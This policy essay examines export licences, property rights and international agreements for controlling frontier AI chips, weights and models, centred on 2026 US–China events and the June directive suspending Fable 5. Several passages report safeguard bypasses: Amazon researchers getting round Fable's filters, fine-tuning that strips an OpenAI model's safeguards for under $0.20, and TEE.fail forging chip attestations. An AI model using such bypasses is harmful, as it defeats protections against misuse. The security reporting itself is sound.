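Supporters of stronger property rights expect them to make the spread of dangerous abilities slower and more orderly. George Whitesides, a Democratic sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told CyberScoop that every month without theft gives another month to build safeguards. His Republican co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, fears that China will stay six to 12 months behind by copying at 5 to 10 percent of the cost, then overtake when American investment falters. If the law made copying riskier, more followers might buy a licence instead. A licence identifies the buyer and can require safeguards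 or inspections, so a government could trace where a model had gone. The seller can also release abilities in stages, which makes a sudden shift in power less likely.

Stronger rights also increase the reward for being first. Suppose two developers are racing, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. If both want to maximise their expected profit, each spends

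(winner's earnings − loser's earnings) ÷ 4

In the table, a licence lets the loser earn $2 billion from customers the winner cannot reach. The cheap licence costs $500 million and the expensive one costs $1.5 billion.

| Legal position | Winner earns | Loser earns | Each spends on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy at once | $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing |
| Exclusive right, no licence | $10 billion | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
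| Exclusive right, cheap licence | $10.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Exclusive right, expensive licence | $11.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.75 billion |

Free copying ends the race but also removes the reason to develop the model. Licensing makes the race less intense only if the loser keeps more than half of what it earns from the licence. A profit-seeking owner would usually ask for too large a share to allow this, so stronger rights might steady the race only if licence fees are limited. Without limits, a few companies could use their rights to collect most of the income from AI and outspend everyone else on the next model.

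The type of property right also affects how much companies publish. A patent requires the inventor to publish the invention and expires after about 20 years. A trade secret lasts only while the owner hides it, so stronger trade secret law rewards companies for publishing less. Less publication could slow a competitor trying to catch up, but it would also raise the risk that rival states miscalculate.

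Toner warned the Senate that developers must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She wants them to share test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model is safe, and how far they have automated their own research. Little of this would help a competitor build a model, and an independent auditor could examine the most sensitive parts inside the company. Congress could therefore pass one law that both strengthens protection for weights and training methods and requires these disclosures.

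## Using national licences to control chips and models

Export licensing lets a government decide in advance whether a chip or model can leave the country, even when the owner wants to sell it, whereas a property right lets a developer sue after someone has copied its model. The United States has used export licences since 2022 to keep its best AI chips from China, and in June 2026 it applied a licence requirement to a finished model for the first time.

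### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter first checks whether the item has its own entry on a control list, then checks the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for China but not for Canada.

Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the buyer and the intended use. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the licence rule for advanced chips depends on where a company is headquartered (Crowell & Moring, 2026), so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia faces the same rule as its parent in Shenzhen. An unlisted item can also need a licence if the exporter knows that a hostile state's military intelligence service will use it.

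If a laboratory in California lets a Chinese engineer on a work visa read controlled chip designs, US law treats this as an export to China, even if the designs never leave the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents.

BIS normally sets these requirements in published rules, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company immediately by sending it an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a broader rule.

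Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a company can owe civil penalties even if it broke the rules by accident. But smugglers don't apply for licences, and US officials often have no power to search the country where the goods end up.

### Britain's ban on machinery exports

Britain tried a similar policy during the Industrial Revolution. Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating, and later banned exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice at an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 having memorised the designs. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824, and the government then began to license some machine exports. Parliament lifted the machinery ban in 1843, when British engineering firms wanted foreign customers and foreign workshops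 were already making rival machines.

Britain's ban on exporting machinery failed mainly because a good mechanic could rebuild a machine from memory or from one smuggled example. Training methods are just as easy to carry away, and copying model weights doesn't even require a mechanic's skill. But a rival with a single Nvidia chip still can't make another without a leading-edge factory, so chip controls should stay effective for longer than Britain's ban did.

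### Chip rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them (BIS, 2023). The first version of the rule applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the speed of the H100 but had slower links. The 2023 revision covered the H800 by judging chips mainly on their processing power, so Nvidia introduced the much weaker H20. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, but it allowed sales again that summer.

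In late 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a far stronger chip. BIS put this into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January. Officials would now judge applications for chips up to the level of the H200 case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register include these:

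- Sales to China must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity from them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to US customers.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the cap could allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. Measured in H100-equivalents, one million H200s would be about one and a half times Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate. A change in licensing policy could therefore transfer more computing power than years of smuggling.

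Far fewer H200 chips seem to have reached mainland China than the US allowed. The first arrived at ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had a US allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland.

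Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At IFP's reported price of $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, or roughly a tenth of what the cap might allow. Another 600,000 were reportedly in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Those would be worth about $16 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales unless it booked most of them in other quarters or had not yet booked them.

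On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without explaining why, that the company had stopped shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume. Until then Beijing had done more than Washington to limit the number of chips. The 600,000 chips had also been largely outside American control, since US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

### Whether to sell

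Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that doing so would be "a disservice to our country". Sales help fund the next generation of chips, and the US government collected a 25 percent tariff on each H200 as it passed through the country. Lawful sales should also take customers away from smugglers. Nvidia had a financial interest in selling, however, and Beijing's import limits weaken the common argument that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because China's government was trying to end that dependence even while its companies were short of chips.

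Opponents of selling AI chips to China want to deny Chinese laboratories computing power and preserve the American lead. IFP adds that sales can directly reduce the computing power available to the United States. It found only weak evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock would deprive US customers, who had mostly moved to newer chips. But making new H200s uses scarce memory and factory capacity. If the supply of memory can't grow, making 100,000 new H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s, and the United States would lose 1.7 times as much processing power as China gained.

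That figure depends on a severe shortage and would shrink as factories expand. The distinction between old stock and new production is more useful to an assessor than the general dispute over whether to sell. Selling chips from either source strengthens China, but sales from old stock take little from US supply, while sales from new production temporarily weaken American developers.

### The diffusion rule and its slow end

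In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US rule to require licences for model weights. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added entry 4E091 to the control list, for the weights of some closed models. The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted weights that a developer had published. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

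BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Commerce had issued a press release on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, but it announced only a planned rescission, as the law firm Pillsbury records. Commerce stopped enforcing the rule but left it in the regulations. Writers often date its end too early. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office, and others give May 2025.

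For 22 months, the United States required a licence to export model weights but did not enforce the requirement. Its export control list now has no entry for them. To prosecute someone for sending stolen weights abroad, the government must rely on trade secret, espionage or computer misuse law, or find some other ground in the export rules.

### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

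A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

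The two sides disagreed about the reason. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them. The company later reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Neither account is independent, but if Anthropic's tests were sound, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this particular ability from foreigners, who could get it from other models.

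The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, a second letter restored access to Mythos for a group of trusted partners and for foreign employees of those partners and Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

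Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and compute for government testing. Through the letter, the government thus won concessions that it could only request under the executive order.

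### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter relied on two powers. US export law lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that Fable's reported hacking skills gave some factual basis for using the second power, but finds no precedent for extending it to all foreigners.

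Even with those powers, Commerce could require a licence only for an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things Commerce might have meant to control. Weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff.

A single answer from a model could also count as an export. If a model gave a user in Russia the design of a missile guidance system, the design would be just as sensitive as if an engineer had sent it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests on models from four leading US developers. Each model produced information on at least one category of weapon that probably fell under arms export rules, even though the testers did not try to bypass its safeguards.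 The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were right. Treating answers as exports is a reason to filter dangerous ones, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the filters did not work.

The letter seems to have treated access itself as the export, which is the weakest of the three theories. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software over the internet is not an export if the user never receives the code. Someone who sends Fable a question likewise receives only the reply.

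Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's best answer, the risk of distillation, unconvincing. The deemed export rule covers only source code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards to it from a finished program.

The House has also acted as if BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the law. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left the question unsettled.

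### How allies and critics reacted

American critics objected mostly to the method. Just Security noted that the administration had boasted of its hands-off approach to AI and had never explained why it singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly welcomed the order, which did little to ease suspicions of a grudge. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

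The reaction abroad was more practical. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, expects the shutdown to encourage more spending on national models, such as one that a group of British defence companies had just announced, and heavier use of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Such projects would have gone ahead anyway, since several predate the order. But if RUSI is right, using this power often would weaken it, because foreign customers would stop depending on models that Washington can switch off.

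The order's effects extended beyond Anthropic. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed without receiving a letter.

### What each licence can stop

| What might leave the country | What a licence can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large direct sales; inspectors can later count what arrived | Resale through front companies that nobody inspects |
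| Compute in foreign data centres | New US chips for operators with known Chinese customers | Customers hidden behind resellers |
| Use of a hosted model | All use, within hours | Training on answers already collected |
| Weights that the developer holds | Lawful transfers to foreign offices, hosts or staff | Theft |
| Published weights | The first publication, if the law requires approval | Use of any copy already downloaded |
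| Know-how | Formal technology transfers and some foreign hiring | What a researcher remembers |

The June directive shows the limit of such controls for models. It cut off lawful customers' access to Fable in a single evening, but a thief with a copy of the weights could have kept using the model for the nearly three weeks that Anthropic's paying customers were without it.

A licence for weights could still make theft harder. Commerce could require a set level of security before letting a developer store weights in a foreign data centre. It could also charge a thief with illegal export without proving that the weights were a trade secret. But licensing would burden developers, because the deemed export rule would require them to keep many foreign researchers away from the weights, including some who help protect them.

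### Remote access and the location of chips

BIS extended its chip rules to foreign customers of data centres in November 2026. The agency said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule attaches the licence to the chips, which avoids the legal puzzle of June. It applies when a supplier knows that the chips will help to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies.

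"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 scores about

2,000 × 8 = 16,000

and the threshold is 12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan was about 50 times as large. On 750 H100s, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take around 20 months, so the rule leaves room for small tenants and not for frontier training.

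BIS counts data centres together if they operate as one, but a Chinese company could still spread its work over many separate sites. Twenty sites with 700 H100s each would make a poor training cluster but would work well for running models.

Morrison Foerster reports that operators who already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS fears diversion from those countries.

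Location checks would help inspectors find diverted chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns it with a secret digital signature, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = 300,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signed reply that reached Singapore within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. A slow reply would prove nothing, since networks are often slow. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also sign replies from a place where the chip isn't. The check wouldn't identify who is using the chip, so it would catch smuggling but not covert rental.

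Checks matter because a manufacturer's assurances may not be enough. At congressional hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known that Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that Nvidia had counted every chip it shipped to Megaspeed.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would require location checks for exported advanced chips. The Remote Access Security Act was still pending at the end of June 2026. There is no sign that either had become law by early December.

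### Licences to train or release a model

Other proposals would license domestic AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress on 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who would test the models | Likely effect on theft |
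|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan, revised version) | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Small, unless the evaluations cover security |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations | Models would wait longer before release, when a stolen copy is worth most |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Meet government standards before release or internal use, and obey any limits on the growth of capabilities | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could slow the creation of models worth stealing, but more people would have access to them |

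The last column is an inference, since Hashim and colleagues do not discuss theft. A release licence controls what the owner does with a model, but it does not stop a thief from using a stolen copy. The MONITOR Act would do more against theft if the regulator refused to approve any model whose weights were poorly protected. It would do more still if that check came before training ended, because the weights may be on the developer's servers for months before it applies to release the model.

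The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a licence for training, because the regulator could limit the "inputs" to a frontier model, which presumably include compute. Such limits could narrow the gap between the best unreleased American model and the best one anyone can download, and so reduce the reward for stealing the unreleased model. The limits would not bind Chinese developers unless Beijing agreed to similar ones. Someone who only wanted to run a stolen model would not need a training licence.

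The draft's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

The White House is running a looser system without a new law. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. A White House group has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

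### How licensing protects large firms

Licences tend to favour companies that are already big, because much of the cost is the same for everyone. If the tests, lawyers and security needed for a licence cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1 percent of annual sales for Anthropic, at its revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026, and 10 percent for a start-up with annual sales of $500 million. A delay in getting the licence also hurts the start-up more if it has no other model to sell while it waits.

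Informal licensing is also biased because officials choose who counts as trusted. RUSI suggests that developers who give the US government early access can gain a commercial advantage. The November chip rule has a similar effect abroad. It exempts buyers headquartered in the US from the new licences for Malaysia and the other four countries if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company there can get chips more easily than a local competitor.

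Large firms also try to shape the rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a leaked bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was.

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small developers by scaling the requirements. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 scaled them by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Duties to prevent theft should depend on what the model can do rather than the developer's size, because a small company with one excellent model needs the same protection as a large one, and a thief would rather attack the company with weaker security. Public money could perhaps help small developers meet these duties.

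## Agreeing licences and limits between rival states

A national licence can slow a rival, but the state that issues it can keep advancing. When the United States withholds chips from China, American models keep improving, and China has as much reason as before to steal them. An agreement could slow both sides and divide one large shift in power into smaller steps, which was enough to avoid war in the earlier bargaining example. It could also let the weaker side lawfully use the stronger side's models, which would leave it with less to gain from theft.

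Governments have twice tried to strike a bargain of this kind over nuclear technology.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would license safer activities, such as research, to national bodies. Once its controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

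The plan relied on ownership because the American experts behind it doubted that inspectors alone could police national plants. If only the authority could lawfully enrich uranium, any other enrichment plant would be proof of cheating, whatever its stated purpose. Baruch also wanted punishments that no state could veto.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy all atomic weapons before settling the controls, while the United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council. Soviet spies had already obtained much of the American bomb design, so Moscow had less need of what the plan offered.

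### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, left an existing inequality in place. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons, and the other members promised never to acquire any. In return, those members got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the members' nuclear material much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

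material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result is well above the measurement error, the inspectors investigate.

Exporting countries had to supplement the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with shared export controls. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common licensing rules, so that a buyer refused by one supplier could not simply go to another.

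Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got round suppliers' export controls by stealing centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Alliances with nuclear powers are probably part of the reason.

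### What carries over when the item can be copied

The IAEA's accounting can detect stolen plutonium because a theft leaves less in the store. Copying a model's weights removes nothing, so the same method would not detect it. Inspectors can count chips this way, though, and Nvidia did this kind of check when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Supplier controls should also work for chips because so few companies can make leading ones, although China's own production would limit their effect.

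Nuclear fuel runs out, so a supplier can punish a customer by stopping deliveries. Access to a model on the owner's servers works similarly, because the owner can end it within hours. Handing over the weights would give up that leverage, like supplying a reactor with fuel for life. A leading state that wants to trade access for restraint should therefore offer hosted use or computing time and keep the weights.

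Hosted access also needs conditions. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from an OpenAI model by retraining it through the company's service on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. A licence would have to forbid such retraining or require tests of the retrained model.

### What to license

Governments could apply licences at four points.

| What needs a licence | Who could issue it | What the licensee gives up | How others could detect cheating |
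|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | National export agencies that follow a common list | Free resale, and secrecy about where the chips are | Stock counts and location checks |
| Large training runs | An international body, or national regulators that notify each other | Runs above an agreed size | Site inspections, electricity use and records from the chips |
| Release of a model | National regulators that apply a common test | Control over the release date | Outsiders can test any public model |
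| Use of a leader's model | The leader's government, or a joint body | Distillation, theft and perhaps military use | The provider's logs, though these don't show what happens to the answers |

National regulators could start sooner, but each would be judging its own country's companies. Gomes favours a multilateral institution with functions like the IAEA's. Third countries would trust it more, but the United States and China would have to let its inspectors into their most secret laboratories.

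### Counting the large sites

A register of large computing sites is the simplest check on training. Each state would declare the location, chips and power supply of every site above a certain size. The other side would compare the declarations with chip sales, satellite images and electricity use, then send inspectors to resolve any differences.

The technology for this already exists, and the largest sites would be hard to hide. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could finish one of the largest training runs of 2025 in nearly eight months, needs about 140 megawatts. A hidden cluster a tenth of that size would need 14 megawatts and take more than six years. But the 38 chips in the earlier example, just enough to run the stolen model, would need only about 53 kilowatts. So a register can help police the training of new models, but it would probably miss a small group running a stolen one.

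The first declarations would be the hardest to check. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate differ by the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s, enough for 13 clusters of 100,000. Chinese owners would also have little reason to declare smuggled chips if Washington then demanded them back. An amnesty for registered chips might produce a more accurate count.

A fixed limit on training compute also weakens as methods improve. At the rate RAND reported for language models, a training run two years later needs one-eighth of the compute to achieve the same result. Stealing training methods would let the thief make these gains faster. To stay effective, the limit would have to fall regularly, and each cut would bring more sites, including smaller ones, under inspection.

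### Locking weights to approved chips

Hardware could make stolen model weights useless to a thief without approved chips. The developer would encrypt the weights and keep the key on a separate server. To get the key, a chip would have to send the server a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the chip and the software it was running. The server would release the key only if the statement matched an approved list. The chip would then decrypt the weights only inside a protected part of its circuits.

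Two governments could agree to each hold half of the key needed to move a model to a new site, so that neither could move it alone. Few governments would accept this for a model that their own armed forces or hospitals needed. Gomes instead proposes that a secure unit on each chip should log training runs and cap the compute available to any job without an attestation.

Only part of this technology was ready in 2026. Nvidia has offered a protected mode since the H100, but Gekker and colleagues still list a tamper-proof module for weights as something to "design and build". Existing protections are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025 American researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. An attacker can use those keys to forge attestations. Today's hardware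 can therefore hinder remote theft, but it could not ensure that a state keeps its promises inside its own data centres.

Old chips would remain a problem for years. If the world's AI compute doubled every nine months and every new chip had a secure unit, the old, unprotected chips would provide about an eighth of the total after 27 months, which is still as much computing power as the whole world had at the start.

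### Why security may have to come first

A state that can steal its rival's models has a reason to favour limits. Suppose both sides agree to halve the pace at which their models improve. A state six months behind would then need a year to match a stolen model through its own work, so the theft would give it an advantage for twice as long. It could obey every limit on training and still gain, because the leader would take longer to pull ahead again.

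Theft also raises the price of a bargain. Let s be the chance that an attempted theft succeeds, and d the chance that the leader detects a failed attempt and cuts off the follower's lawful access. If the stolen model would be worth 1 to the follower, it prefers to stay honest when lawful access is worth more than

s ÷ (s + d − s × d)

If both chances are 50 percent, the leader has to offer access worth two-thirds of the model's full value. If better security cuts the chance of a successful theft to 10 percent, access worth 18 percent is enough. The formula assumes a single attempt and no penalty for a successful theft. A credible threat to withhold chips as well would reduce the offer the leader has to make.

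For these reasons, a leader would be unwise to agree to slow down before it could protect its weights against routine state operations, the level of security RAND calls SL4. Security alone could alarm the follower, since it would also block the spying it uses to judge how far ahead the leader is. Inspections would need to provide some of that information without letting inspectors copy the weights.

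### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but they have announced no shared limits on chips, training or release.

After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed on government talks about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders also endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu compared the official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) and found that the two sides meant different things by the phrase.

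The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The talks did not cover chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

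The hotline followed that week, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American statement announces a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement uses "AI incidents". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

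Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Bessent has described it as a way for each side to warn of serious incidents involving its own models. A government that suspected a theft could perhaps use the channel to ask about it before acting, but would have no way to check the answer.

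In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise is also hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile strike cannot tell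 whether a person approved it. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Proposals for a shared pace

Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on AI safety. He also proposes a US law to regulate the pace of frontier development, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He welcomes the hotline but thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

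His plan has no clear equivalent of the access that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to states without nuclear weapons. China would have to accept a slower pace while the United States kept denying it chips, and Anthropic would keep an advantage over its Chinese competitors. Beijing might still agree if it feared losing control of AI more than falling behind.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, and eventually to use it. In their judgement, such a halt would carry a low risk of war, but they accept that it would be difficult to arrange, would delay AI's benefits and might have to last for decades. A halt would be easier to police than a shared pace of development in one respect, because any large training run would violate it, just as any national enrichment plant would have violated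 the Baruch Plan.

### Chinese views and the main objections

Chinese officials support cooperation in general terms. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against security risks from AI and ensure it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and credits the May summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

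Other Chinese commentators are more suspicious. According to Asia Times (2026), they think Washington sought talks because it feared losing its lead, and that more controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American accusations of theft add to the mistrust, but that experts still see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management. Protecting weights from criminals and terrorists could be a sensible place to start, since neither government gains if a third party steals its models.

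Critics of mutual sabotage object that a rival's AI work is hard to observe, and the same problem applies to agreed limits. Inspectors would help monitor large training runs but would do little to detect secret copies of weights or better methods, so an agreement that depended on controlling either would be very hard to verify.

Countries without frontier developers complain that a deal between Washington and Beijing could protect the two leaders' position, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected that of the five nuclear powers. According to a count Gomes cites, the United States and China together had 49 public cloud regions with graphics processors, and the rest of the world had 52. He argues that if the two leaders also restricted open-weight models, some users elsewhere would turn to foreign suppliers or unsupervised systems, and regulators would see less of what they were doing.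 He thinks subsidised access to monitored cloud services would keep more of those users where regulators could oversee them. China has its own offer to such countries, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 states, most in the Global South.
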